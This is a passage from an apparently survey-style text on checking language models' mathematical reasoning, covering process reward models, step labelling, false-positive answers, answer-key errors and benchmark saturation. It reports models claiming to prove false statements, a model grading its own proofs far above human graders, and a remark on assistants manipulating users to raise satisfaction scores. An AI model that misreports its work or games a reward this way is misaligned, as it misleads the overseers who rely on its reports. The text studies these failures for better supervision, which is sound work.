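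Labellers stopped at the first incorrect step, which keeps the comparison between the two kinds of training simple. For a correct solution, an outcome label and a full set of step labels contain the same information, since every step is right. For an incorrect one, the outcome label shows only that there is an error, while the step labels also show where it is. Stopping at the first error also keeps the human effort similar, since a person who judges a solution without an answer key has to look for its first mistake anyway.

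Most of the solutions labellers saw had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process reward model, so the model must have scored at least one step in each incorrectly. From a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues estimate that choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random.

### What 800,000 labels achieved

The 12,000 problems included 4,500 from the MATH test set, so Lightman and colleagues tested their models on the remaining 500. They generated 1,860 solutions to each problem and had the reward model choose one. The process reward model chose a solution with the right final answer for 78.2 per cent of the problems when each solution's score was the product of its step scores, and for 77.6 per cent when it was the lowest step score. The process reward model clearly beat both the outcome reward model and majority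 voting, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority voting.

Step checking therefore reliably beat a vote, which the prompting methods in Mirzaei's comparison could not do. It helps most when right answers are rare. One example that Lightman and colleagues chose is a solution that simplifies tan 100° + 4 sin 100° to −√3. The solver managed this in about one attempt in a thousand, so 1,860 attempts would contain about two correct solutions. A vote would almost certainly miss them, but the process reward model ranked a correct one first.

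The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the comparison between them was not quite fair. Lightman and colleagues repeated it with smaller models trained on identical sets of solutions, using the large process reward model instead of human labellers to supply either step labels or outcome labels. Training on step labels gave better results at every amount of data. They attribute this to hard problems, where outcome labels are difficult to learn from because most solutions are wrong and the label doesn't show why. Uesato and colleagues had found in 2022 that the two kinds of training gave similar final accuracy on school word problems. Lightman and colleagues attribute that result to the smaller number of step labels in the 2022 study.

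Because MATH problems circulate online, some of them might have been in GPT-4's training data. Lightman and colleagues therefore added questions from exams too recent to be in that data. These came from Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take in college-level subjects, and from two American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). Each method chose from 100 solutions per question. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

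| Exam | Questions | Process reward model | Outcome reward model | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2 | 49.1 | 32.8 |
| All | 234 | 72.9 | 63.8 | 61.3 |

The process reward model got about 27 more questions right than majority voting, and about 17 of those were on the AMC exams, where the solver was weakest. Its lead on each of the three AP exams was two to five questions, which could partly be luck. The outcome reward model did worse than voting on all three AP exams.

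These are good results for supervising steps, but an answer key helped at several points. The researchers used it to identify wrong solutions, which were the ones worth labelling, and to grade the test. It also helped labellers notice their own misunderstandings. Lightman and colleagues note that the answers to most MATH problems are easy to check, but they don't expect this to remain true in more complex domains.

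### Labels without human labellers

Several teams have replaced the human labellers with sampling. In the method of *Math-Shepherd* (2023), a program cuts a solution off after some step and has a language model finish it several times. It then compares the final answers with the key. The share of completions that end in the right answer is

c = (completions with the right answer) / (all completions).

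If three of eight completions are right, c is 0.375. The step's label is either this number or, as in *Math-Shepherd*, "correct" whenever c is above zero.

Such a label measures whether the model can still reach the right answer from that point, not whether the step is correct. If a solution to the bakery problem includes the step 36 ÷ 2 = 17, but one of eight completions corrects the mistake and ends with $81, the wrong step counts as correct. The opposite error occurs on hard problems. If the model reaches the right answer only once in a thousand attempts, even after a correct first line, all eight completions will fail about 99 per cent of the time and the line will count as wrong.

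Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, greatly reduced the computation needed for labelling with a method called OmegaPRM, which finds the first error by repeated halving. It cuts the solution in the middle and samples completions from there. If any completion is right, it assumes the first half is sound and searches the second half. Otherwise it searches the first. A solution in 16 pieces needs 4 tests instead of 16, or 32 completions instead of 128. The method also stores completions and reuses them for further labels. With the same amount of computation, it produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from testing every step. Luo and colleagues trained on 1.5 million of the 15 million. They left out problems that were too easy or too hard for the model, where the labels would have been least reliable.

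They report that Gemini Pro's score on the 500 MATH problems rose from 51 to 69.4 per cent. Most of that gain came from a plain vote among 64 solutions, which scored 67.2. Weighting the votes by the new process reward model's scores added 2.2 points, while using a model trained on the human labels of PRM800K added only 0.4. Sampled labels were thus at least as useful as human ones for choosing among solutions, although neither improved much on the plain vote in this test.

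Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known answer for every question. It can reduce the work of checking steps on mathematics problems with an answer key, but it can't label the steps of a proof or of a comparison between two transit systems, where a supervisor would need step labels most.

### Finding the first error in harder problems

Choosing a good solution from many is a lenient test of a checker, because it can misjudge many steps and still rank a correct solution first. Measuring accuracy on single steps is also misleading, because most steps are correct. In *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) had a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model judge 1,152 steps from PRM800K, of which 129 contained an error. The model judged about 79 per cent of the steps correctly, compared with the 89 per cent it would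 have scored by approving every step.

Ye and colleagues also asked the model for ten critiques of each step, to see whether disagreement among them would reveal its mistaken verdicts. Disagreement had limited success, since given one correct and one mistaken verdict, it would mark the mistaken one as more doubtful about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter test, in which a model has to identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The 3,400 solutions come from twelve open models and cover GSM8K, MATH and two sets with Olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of a checker's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one. A checker with accuracies of 90 and 60 per cent gets 72, and one that marks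 every solution correct gets 0.

The task in this test is to find only the first error, because later steps are hard to classify. If one line gives x = 2 when the correct value is 3, later lines may apply valid algebra to the wrong number. A supervisor who saw only one of those later lines would have no reason to reject it.

Even people found these solutions hard to check. The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and didn't have to solve the problems themselves, but they hesitated when they were unsure how a problem should be solved, so Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions. This is a problem for the idea of checking steps separately, since the experts evidently wanted to know how the whole problem should be solved before they would judge a single step. Three experts judged each solution at first, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. Zheng and colleagues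 discarded about 30 per cent of the solutions because no three of the five experts gave the same verdict.

The table shows how agreement among the experts fell as the problems got harder. It also gives the F1 scores Zhou and Zhang report for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a large process reward model, and for their own checker, which is given only the premises of each statement and can use algebra software and a logic solver.

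| Problems | First three experts agreed, solutions with an error (%) | First three experts agreed, solutions without one (%) | Process reward model (F1) | Zhou and Zhang's checker (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7 | 95.9 | 87.3 | 77.2 |
| MATH | 59.4 | 91.9 | 80.6 | 73.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8 | 85.0 | 74.3 | 76.1 |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8 | 80.1 | 71.1 | 69.5 |

The process reward model scores 16 points lower on the hardest set than on school problems. Zhou and Zhang's more local checker scores ten points below it on school problems but drops only about eight, and the two are roughly equal on the Olympiad-level sets. Seeing little of the solution apparently lowers a checker's score on hard problems less than one might expect, though the software may account for part of that.

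Checkers have improved since then, but less than solvers have. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models from 2026: Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models' average F1 scores on *ProcessBench* were between 80 and 85, compared with 78 for the process reward model in the table.

The solutions in ProcessBench are now rather old and short. *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses answers that leading models gave to open-ended questions, mostly from very recent Olympiads, where the mistakes are likely to be subtler. It also counts every step that derives from an earlier mistake as wrong. The same four commercial models scored between 81 and 86 per cent on it, while guessing whether a whole answer is right would score 50 per cent. A small model trained on PRM800K came within two points of the best of them on ProcessBench but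 23 points behind on *Hard2Verify*, so anyone who had tested it only on ProcessBench would have greatly overestimated it.

Training on pseudo-labels instead of real step annotations has not solved the problem of locating errors either. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model trained this way got a very low F1 on ProcessBench. The best overall result came from a model with additional large-scale step supervision.

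### Labels from a proof assistant

Sampled completions can't supply step labels for proofs, so Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues took the labels from the proof assistant Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically. They gave a language model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, a theorem and asked for a proof in numbered steps, each written once in ordinary prose and once as a Lean command. Lean then checked the commands in order. The model didn't see the results, so it couldn't repair its mistakes. The researchers labeled every step before the first failure as right and the rest as wrong.

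A Lean command can fail even when the mathematics is sound, for example because of a syntax error. A second model therefore read the error message, tried once to repair the command if the syntax was wrong, and otherwise classified the failure. The final collection has 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 steps, all labelled automatically.

The team then trained copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B, on either these labels or PRM800K's, with the same number of training updates. The tests use different scoring rules, so the scores (all out of 100) can only be compared within a row.

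| Test | Untrained | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on Lean's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench (the team's own) | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |

Training on Lean's labels gave better results on every test except ProcessBench, whose solutions resemble those in PRM800K. The team did not compare Lean's labels with a language model's labels on the same proofs, so part of the advantage may come from training on proofs, whatever the source of the labels. Another copy of the model, trained to solve problems, became much better at solving them but no better at checking.

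The checker gave only a small improvement when the team used it to choose among proofs of Olympiad-level problems. Given 16 proofs, it picked a correct one 35.9 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for random choice, so a supervisor who relied on it would still accept a bad proof in most cases.

The labels are also less certain than their origin suggests. In a first audit, Claude Opus 5 disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. Most of these disagreements involved failures in the formal version, and the team removed such proofs. The team kept the two largest classes of mathematical error, but the auditor considered 13 of the 30 steps it checked in each class sound. It may have been wrong about some of them, but even with Lean's strict checking, a model still has to judge which failures are real.

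Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also found some evidence that models make the same mistakes. In one set of runs, all four commercial models mislabelled the same 26 of 200 proofs. Given their accuracies of 72 to 80 per cent, fewer than one such proof would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of the 26 are due to the labelling rules, which count an argument that stops too early as wrong at its last step, and three of the four models come from the company whose models wrote the proofs. Still, a supervisor who treated agreement among all four as confirmation would be much too confident.

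### A million steps with the split given in advance

The most impressive demonstration of step checking so far used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The goal is to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves with D disks, so twenty disks take at least 1,048,575. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, note that leading language models usually managed five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) and failed almost completely beyond that. Their system used relatively small models and solved a version with over a million moves without an error.

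Each call to the model received only what it needed for one move, and returned the move and the new position. The system repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.95 and a lead of three votes, the error rate per step is about 1 in 7,000. That is low enough for forty steps but would leave about 150 errors in a million. With a lead of six votes, a million-step run succeeds about 98 per cent of the time. Each extra vote in the lead divides the error rate by about 19, so the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

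Voting on whole solutions would not work here, because even a worker that got each move right 99 per cent of the time would almost never produce a complete correct solution. Splitting the task therefore has an advantage over a solo solver that it lacked on short word problems.

The formula works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step. If p is 0.4 at one move, requiring a lead of six votes makes the right answer win only 8 per cent of the time, so voting makes a shared mistake worse. Meyerson and colleagues tried to reduce such mistakes by discarding responses with warning signs such as bad formatting, on the grounds that a model that gets the format wrong may also have reasoned badly.

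The puzzle also removes the hardest part of decomposition. Meyerson and colleagues assume that the definition of a step is given and treat how to find good splits as a separate, open question. Optimal procedures for the puzzle are well known, every step has the same form, and the next worker needs to know nothing about earlier steps except the position of the disks. The run shows that many small, reliable steps can add up to a very long, reliable solution, but it provides no evidence that anyone could find such steps for an unfamiliar problem.

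Even in puzzles like this, isolating each step can let errors go undetected. *LEAD* (2026) includes a similar method, with one isolated call per move, among its baselines for the Towers of Hanoi and for Checkers Jumping, where two blocks of pieces have to swap places. The paper distinguishes between choosing a wrong move and writing down the wrong position after a right one. The next call cannot detect an error in the position, because it is not given the previous position.

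### What a local check misses

An omitted case is easy to miss because every written step can look right. Lightman and colleagues give an example of an error that their process reward model failed to catch. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers. The task is to find the chance that both bags end up with the same colours as before. The solution correctly counts 5 × 6 = 30 possible outcomes. It then says the two must exchange balls of the same colour, and since there are five colours, the chance is 5/30. But after Alice's move, Bob has two balls of the colour she chose and can return either one, so there are ten favourable outcomes and the chance is 1/3. To catch the error, a checker has to keep track of what is in Bob's bag while reading a step about colours.

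A condition can also disappear several steps before its absence matters. Take the equation √(x + 3) = x − 3. Squaring gives x + 3 = x² − 6x + 9, or x² − 7x + 6 = 0, whose roots are 1 and 6. The algebra is correct, but 1 doesn't solve the original equation, since √4 is 2 and 1 − 3 is −2. The left side can't be negative, so x has to be at least 3, and squaring removed that condition. A checker who receives only the quadratic and its claimed roots will rightly approve them. Giving each checker the premises that a step uses doesn't help, because a condition that the solver forgot won't be among them.

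A step can also be valid but lead nowhere. Someone simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100° can correctly replace sin 100° with cos 10° or 2 sin 50° cos 50°, or tan 100° with −1/tan 10°, and keep making such substitutions without ever reaching −√3. Early in the labelling, each solution continued from a randomly chosen step that a labeller had marked positive, or neutral if none was positive. Lightman and colleagues report that this often led to long runs of reasonable steps that made hardly any progress. Labellers could mark such steps "neutral", but the final scoring treated neutral steps as positive, so a step that made no progress could score as well as one that did.

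An extreme case among the 26 proofs that all four commercial models misjudged was meant to show that a certain sum of quadratics is zero at two different numbers. The proof establishes an inequality, introduces the letter S for a sum in its nineteenth step, and stops without finding either number, yet all four models accepted every step.

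## What a correct final answer shows

Checking every step is difficult, so most experimenters grade only the final answer. Nearly all the scores that show one way of splitting problems beating another come from this kind of grading. It is easy to do and hard to dispute, but a solver can get the right answer through wrong steps or from memory, and sometimes the answer key is wrong.

### Comparing an answer with the key

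Every answer in GSM8K is a whole number, so Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) could grade answers by exact string matching in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. This method compares two answers character by character, so even whole numbers need tidying first, because "14", "14.0" and "14 sodas" are different strings. In MATH and the Olympiad-level sets, the answer may also be a fraction, an interval or a function. A grading program can strip out spaces and units and then use algebra software to test whether two expressions differ by zero, so it can accept ½ − √2/2 when the key has (1 − √2)/2.

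A program that misses such an equivalence marks a right answer wrong. Majority voting relies on the same matching, so a missed equivalence can also change the result of a vote. If three of ten attempts give (1 − √2)/2, three give ½ − √2/2 and four give the same wrong answer, a vote that compares answers as strings picks the wrong answer even though six attempts were right.

Developers usually instruct models to put the answer in a box so that it is easy to find. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) found that boxing the answer can change it. One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) asks for all positive integers k with a certain property, and the correct answer is all even k. QwQ, an open model from Alibaba, worked out that every even number has the property but then boxed only 2.

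### Right answers from wrong steps

A trace is the written sequence of steps that leads to an answer. A solution is a false positive if its final answer is correct but at least one step is wrong. The trace error rate is the share of solutions with correct final answers that are false positives. Cobbe and colleagues noted in 2021 that flawed reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer on GSM8K, and Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind later measured how often this happens.

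Researchers trained a language model with 70 billion parameters in two main ways. The first used only final answers. They gave the model five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each training problem, and trained it on those whose answers matched the key, repeating this cycle several times. The second trained the model to imitate the complete human-written solutions in GSM8K. A final answer is at most four tokens long and a full solution runs to hundreds, so training on final answers needs far less human writing.

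Two raters then read solutions to 200 problems that each model had answered correctly, and marked the first major mistake in each, if any. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something false, or if the solver would have had to undo it to reach the right answer. The table gives error rates as percentages. Each model wrote 96 solutions to every test problem, and one was chosen by majority vote or by an outcome reward model.

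| Trained on | Solution chosen by | Final-answer error | Trace error | Range of trace error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Vote | 23.5 | 19.8 | 7.9–31.7 |
| Human solutions | Vote | 22.3 | 11.4 | 4.8–18.0 |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 | 2.1–22.8 |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 | 0.6–8.3 |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning with an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 | 0.0–6.8 |

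With voting, the model trained on final answers and the model trained to imitate human solutions differed by only one point in final-answer error, but the first had a much higher trace error. Together, these rates imply that the model trained on final answers produced a right answer with no wrong step on about 61 per cent of problems (0.765 × 0.802), seven or eight points below the model that imitated human solutions, which did so on about 69 per cent. The best system did so on about 84 per cent.

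The trace error rates are rather uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The low end of each range includes only solutions that both raters called flawed, the high end includes those that either rater did, and the main figure is the midpoint. For the model in the top row, the raters disagreed about nearly a quarter of the solutions. For the best system, they never agreed that a solution was flawed. Still, training on final answers looks worse than imitating human solutions at both ends of the range, whether a vote or a reward model chose the solution.

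Uesato and colleagues show one false positive that they chose because it was especially bad. The problem says that Tyrion changes his face mask two times every time he goes out, and that he goes out three times a day, and asks how many masks he uses every 2 days. The model correctly finds 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then writes that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day", multiplies 6 by 2 and gives the correct answer, 12. A supervisor who checks steps ought to reject the one that says there are "2 days in a day". One could argue that the model reasoned well and wrote badly, since its arithmetic and choice of operations are correct, but the supervisor has only the writing to go on.

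In the table, the outcome reward model lowered trace error as well as final-answer error, although it was trained only on final-answer grades. Trace error is measured only on solutions with correct final answers, so a reward model that merely recognised correct answers could not have lowered it. Its scores must have depended to some extent on whether the steps were correct. At the level of individual steps, its predictions agreed with human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained to predict only 77 per cent.

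Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the final answer, which the reward model would have to do to predict the final-answer label. The way the labels work probably also contributes. If a solution has three correct steps and then a mistake that makes the final answer wrong, the final-answer label marks all four steps as incorrect. A reward model given only the first three steps can't predict the mistake, so it will tend to score them as correct, which matches the human step labels.

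Choosing training solutions with a reward model trained on final answers can therefore work better than choosing them by the final answers themselves. When the team started from the five worked examples, trace error was 5.5 per cent if solutions were chosen by the outcome reward model and 12.4 per cent if they were chosen by final answer.

Uesato and colleagues warn that process and outcome are likely to align less closely in other fields than in mathematics. In mathematics, a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, so rewarding right answers mostly rewards right steps. In other fields, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, for example when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting more satisfaction.

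### False positives on competition problems

Even within mathematics, a correct answer is weaker evidence of correct reasoning when the problem is harder. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read solutions to problems from MATH, AIME and Omni-MATH. A 72-billion-parameter mathematics model wrote 256 solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked one. The share of right answers that came from flawed solutions rose with the difficulty of the problem set. One flawed solution gives ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as about 3.32, when it is about 3.85, but still ends with the right answer.

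Generating more solutions raised the number of right answers but did not close the gap between right answers and sound solutions. False positives were particularly common under pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts gives the right answer. None of the models in these experiments wrote the long chains of reasoning that are now usual, so the rates are out of date.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on final answers and allowed it 1,024 attempts at each problem from AIME 2024. It reached the right answer at least once on about 58 per cent of the problems, but by sound reasoning on only 26.7 per cent. Rewarding the model for following a grading scheme written for each problem raised the figure for sound reasoning to 62.6 per cent.

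Four annotators sorted this model's false positives into types. In the most common type, with 34 cases, the model performs an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x when x might be zero. Other solutions rely on numerical luck, as when someone cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets the right answer, 1/4. In a Miracle Step, the right answer appears with no derivation. For example, one problem asks for all pairs of functions f and g on the positive integers that satisfy a complicated equation. The model tries two pairs that fail, then suddenly tries the right pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1. It checks the equation only for n = 1 and, after another mistake, concludes that no other pair works.

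Larger models made the same kinds of mistakes. Mang and colleagues gave leading models of 2025 a set of 32 problems on which every right answer from their small model had been a false positive. GPT-5 got 29 right, 4 of them by flawed reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 27 right, 8 by flawed reasoning, and o4-mini got 25 right, 12 by flawed reasoning. The rates of flawed reasoning would be much lower on ordinary problems, since the team chose this set to provoke false positives.

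*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) gives a better estimate for ordinary competition problems. The researchers collected solutions with correct final answers to recent competition problems, and judges with experience of olympiads or olympiad selection decided whether each was a valid proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer scores. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only about 8 per cent of its accuracy but o3 lost almost 30 per cent, a large difference that did not appear in their final-answer scores.

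Grading errors could account for much of Gemini's smaller loss, but not for o3's. When two judges graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4 per cent of the time. If each judge errs independently with probability p, then (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, so p is about 5 per cent. Judges with that error rate would reject about one in twenty correct proofs.

A solution can also be entirely sound without showing what the problem-setter hoped to test. One of the AIME problems in Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, an assessment that xAI commissioned in 2025, takes the parabola y = x² − 4, rotates it by 60° counterclockwise around the origin and asks where the two curves meet in the fourth quadrant. Language models typically rotated the equation, substituted y = x² − 4 and solved

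3x⁴ + 2√3x³ − 25x² − 6√3x + 40 = 0.

A clever solver can notice that, because the parabola is symmetric, rotating it has the same effect as reflecting it in the line y = −√3x. The point must lie on that line, which leaves only x² + √3x − 4 = 0 to solve. An experimenter who chose this problem to see whether a team could find the reflection could not tell from a right answer whether the team had found it.

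Letting the workers run code can change the task even more. Another AIME problem is to count the triples of positive integers a, b, c, none larger than 3⁶, for which a³ + b³ + c³ is a multiple of 3⁷. No model in Epoch AI's data had solved it without tools, but a short program can count them.

### Answers and proofs

Problems that require a proof remove most of these shortcuts, because graders assess the argument. Petrov and colleagues gave eleven models the six problems of USAMO 2025, four times each, and had experts grade the proofs. The best model, an update of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 out of 42 points, or 30 per cent, and most models got less than 5 per cent. At the time, leading models did about as well as top human contestants in competitions that grade only the final answer.

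The most common failure was flawed logic, and models often dismissed a crucial step as trivial. They also checked a pattern in a few small cases and then asserted that it always holds. *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) reports the same habit, along with circular arguments and invented facts, in solutions to problems of International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) standard. Guessing from small cases works quite well when only a number is needed, so training on final answers is unlikely to discourage it.

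Proof scores have since risen rapidly. MathArena, a platform run mainly by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests new models on new competitions. The table shows some of its spring 2026 results, in per cent, as reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026).

| Model | Final-answer contests | USAMO 2026 proofs | False statements not "proved" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 98.2 | 71.7 |
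| GPT-5.4 | 82.3 | 95.2 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8 | 74.4 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1 | 60.7 | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3 | 47.0 | 4.5 |

Final-answer scores are a poor guide to proof scores for the models other than GPT-5.5, which has nearly perfect proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 scores only four points lower than GPT-5.4 on answers but gets half as many marks as GPT-5.4 for proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than GPT-5.4 on answers but 21 points lower on proofs. The contests differ in difficulty, and the MathArena team considers six proof problems too few to compare models reliably, but gaps this large probably aren't all due to chance.

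A similar division between the strongest models and the rest appeared at the 2026 IMO. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), by the makers of the agent system AutoFyn, gave full marks to complete proofs and none to proofs that left an essential step unproved. A second model audited each proof, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems. The weaker models failed Problem 3 in all eighteen of their runs.

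For the last column of the MathArena table, the MathArena team took true statements from the abstracts of recent papers, made them false, and asked models to prove them. A model passed if it pointed out that the statement was false or admitted that it had no proof. Most models usually claimed to have proved it. Dekoninck and colleagues had seen similar overconfidence on genuine problems, where models admitted failure in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions. Competitions never include false statements to prove, but someone who splits a problem badly can easily create one as a subproblem. A worker that "proves" whatever it receives would then hide the bad split, and a high competition score would not rule this out.

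Grading proofs well is still difficult to automate. When Petrov and colleagues had models grade the USAMO 2025 proofs with a marking scheme and a correct solution, o3-mini gave its own attempts an average of 19.5 points, while human graders gave them 0.9. MathArena's later results are much better. GPT-5.4's grades for three models on USAMO 2026 were within a point of the final scores, although Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6 66.1 per cent when the final score was 47.0. In that comparison, people reviewed grades that models had already assigned, so the agreement may look closer than it would have with independent grading.

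Other recent evidence is less encouraging. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on expert-graded solutions to USAMO 2025 and found that even the best had considerable room for improvement. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports that model judges of university-level proofs tend not to give zero to a solution with some coherent content, even if it is irrelevant to the problem. Replacing final answers with proofs therefore makes a test more demanding, but people still need to mark at least some of it.

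### Mistakes in the key

The printed answer to the GSM8K problem about Tina's sodas is 11, but the correct answer is 14. Final-answer grading would reject a solver who gives 14 and accept one who repeats the printed solution's stray 3. If serious errors and ambiguities affect 1.7 per cent of GSM8K, as its makers estimated, they affect about 22 of the 1,319 test problems. That hardly mattered when models failed half the test. Today, a model that makes 13 real mistakes might appear to make 35, and most of those could be due to errors in the answer key.

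Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found that label errors had been hiding real failures. They revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove wrong labels and ambiguous questions, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks. GSM8K-Platinum is a similar revision of the GSM8K test set. On the cleaned problems, leading models of the time still failed some elementary word problems, and the failures followed previously unidentified patterns.

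The answer keys for much harder problems are not necessarily better. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a largely private collection of very difficult problems written by mathematicians. Its hardest level, Tier 4, originally had 50 problems, and in June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

Wrong labels distort a comparison between a team and a solo baseline less than they distort either score alone, because both are graded against the same answer key. If both give the right answer to a mislabelled problem, both lose the point. Ambiguous problems are worse for the team. If a splitter reads "half of the people" differently from the problem's author, everyone who works on the pieces inherits that reading, while ten solo attempts may produce both readings and let a vote decide between them.

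### Problems a model has seen before

GSM8K, MATH and old AIME papers are all online, so a model may have seen a test problem and its answer during training. To check for this, Mang and colleagues had their small model give a final answer with no steps and listed its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was on the list for 33 to 73 per cent of problems, depending on the set. AIME has a thousand possible answers, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6.4 per cent of the time. The right answer was also on the list for 83 per cent of the problems where the model had used a Miracle Step, compared with 63 per cent for other false positives.

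Mang and colleagues conclude that memory is probably an important cause of Miracle Steps, with the model jumping to a memorized answer when its derivation fails. But the evidence is indirect. For a problem whose answer is 809, the candidates included 807, 808 and 810, which could also result from a rough calculation.

A more direct test is to write new problems of the same kind and see whether scores drop. GSM1k, for example, was made to resemble GSM8K. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes a similar approach for competitions, in which each new contest's problems are added as soon as possible after the event. The problems must also be new to each model tested. GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026, two months after AIME 2026, so its score on that contest is weaker evidence than a score on problems that came out after its training data ended. The 2026 IMO problems, which require proofs, came out after the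 training data ended for all the models that AutoFyn's makers tested.

For word problems, at least, the results of Hosseini and colleagues on altered GSM8K questions suggest that memory doesn't explain most of the success.

Using new problems prevents memorisation from biasing a decomposition test. If the problem is familiar, a solo solver who sees all of it can recognise it, but a worker who sees only "What is half of 36?" can't, so the team may lose even if splitting works well. Memorisation can also favour the team, because a splitter that recognises the problem can write subquestions that lead straight to the remembered answer, making the team appear better at finding a split than it is.

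### When one model solves everything

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Petrov and colleagues already considered GSM8K and MATH effectively solved in 2025. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97 per cent on both AIME 2026 and a comparable contest, the February 2026 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament.

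FrontierMath stayed difficult only a little longer. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5 per cent in July 2025. In September 2026, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected version and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

A test of decomposition needs a task that one worker with limited capacity can't finish. AIME 2026 has 30 problems. If a solo model answers 29 of them correctly, a team can beat it by at most one problem, and a single lucky guess could produce that lead.

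One remedy is to use weaker models. The MathArena team considers saturated contests still useful for evaluating smaller models and for measuring the effect of new methods. Splitting problems is one such method. But false positives are more of a problem with weak models, and a gain may disappear with stronger ones, as the results of Hosseini and colleagues on linked questions suggest.

An experimenter can also keep a strong model and tighten the limit on each worker, for example to the 400 characters that Ought once used. The limit has to include any reasoning the model writes before its answer, or a worker who sees the whole problem could solve all of it when asked only one subquestion. A solo baseline with the same total budget in one piece will still solve nearly everything, so the team is very unlikely to beat it. The experiment then measures how much splitting the work reduces accuracy,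 which is useful because a supervisor might well accept a small loss in exchange for pieces that people can inspect.

Harder problems give models room to improve again, but perhaps not for long. In August 2025 the MathArena team collected 12 competition problems that every model it tested had failed. By the following spring, the best score on them was 80 per cent. The team now also takes questions with definite answers from the abstracts of new research papers, and updates the set every month. GPT-5.5 scored 74 per cent on these research questions.

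False positives also tend to become more common as problems get harder, so a correct final answer is the weakest evidence of sound reasoning on the problems that still challenge a strong model. Having people read the solutions takes a lot of work but is feasible. For the Open Proof Corpus, 13 judges graded more than 5,000 proofs in four weeks, and researchers could learn a good deal from a decomposition experiment with a few hundred.

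## Handing a problem on in short turns

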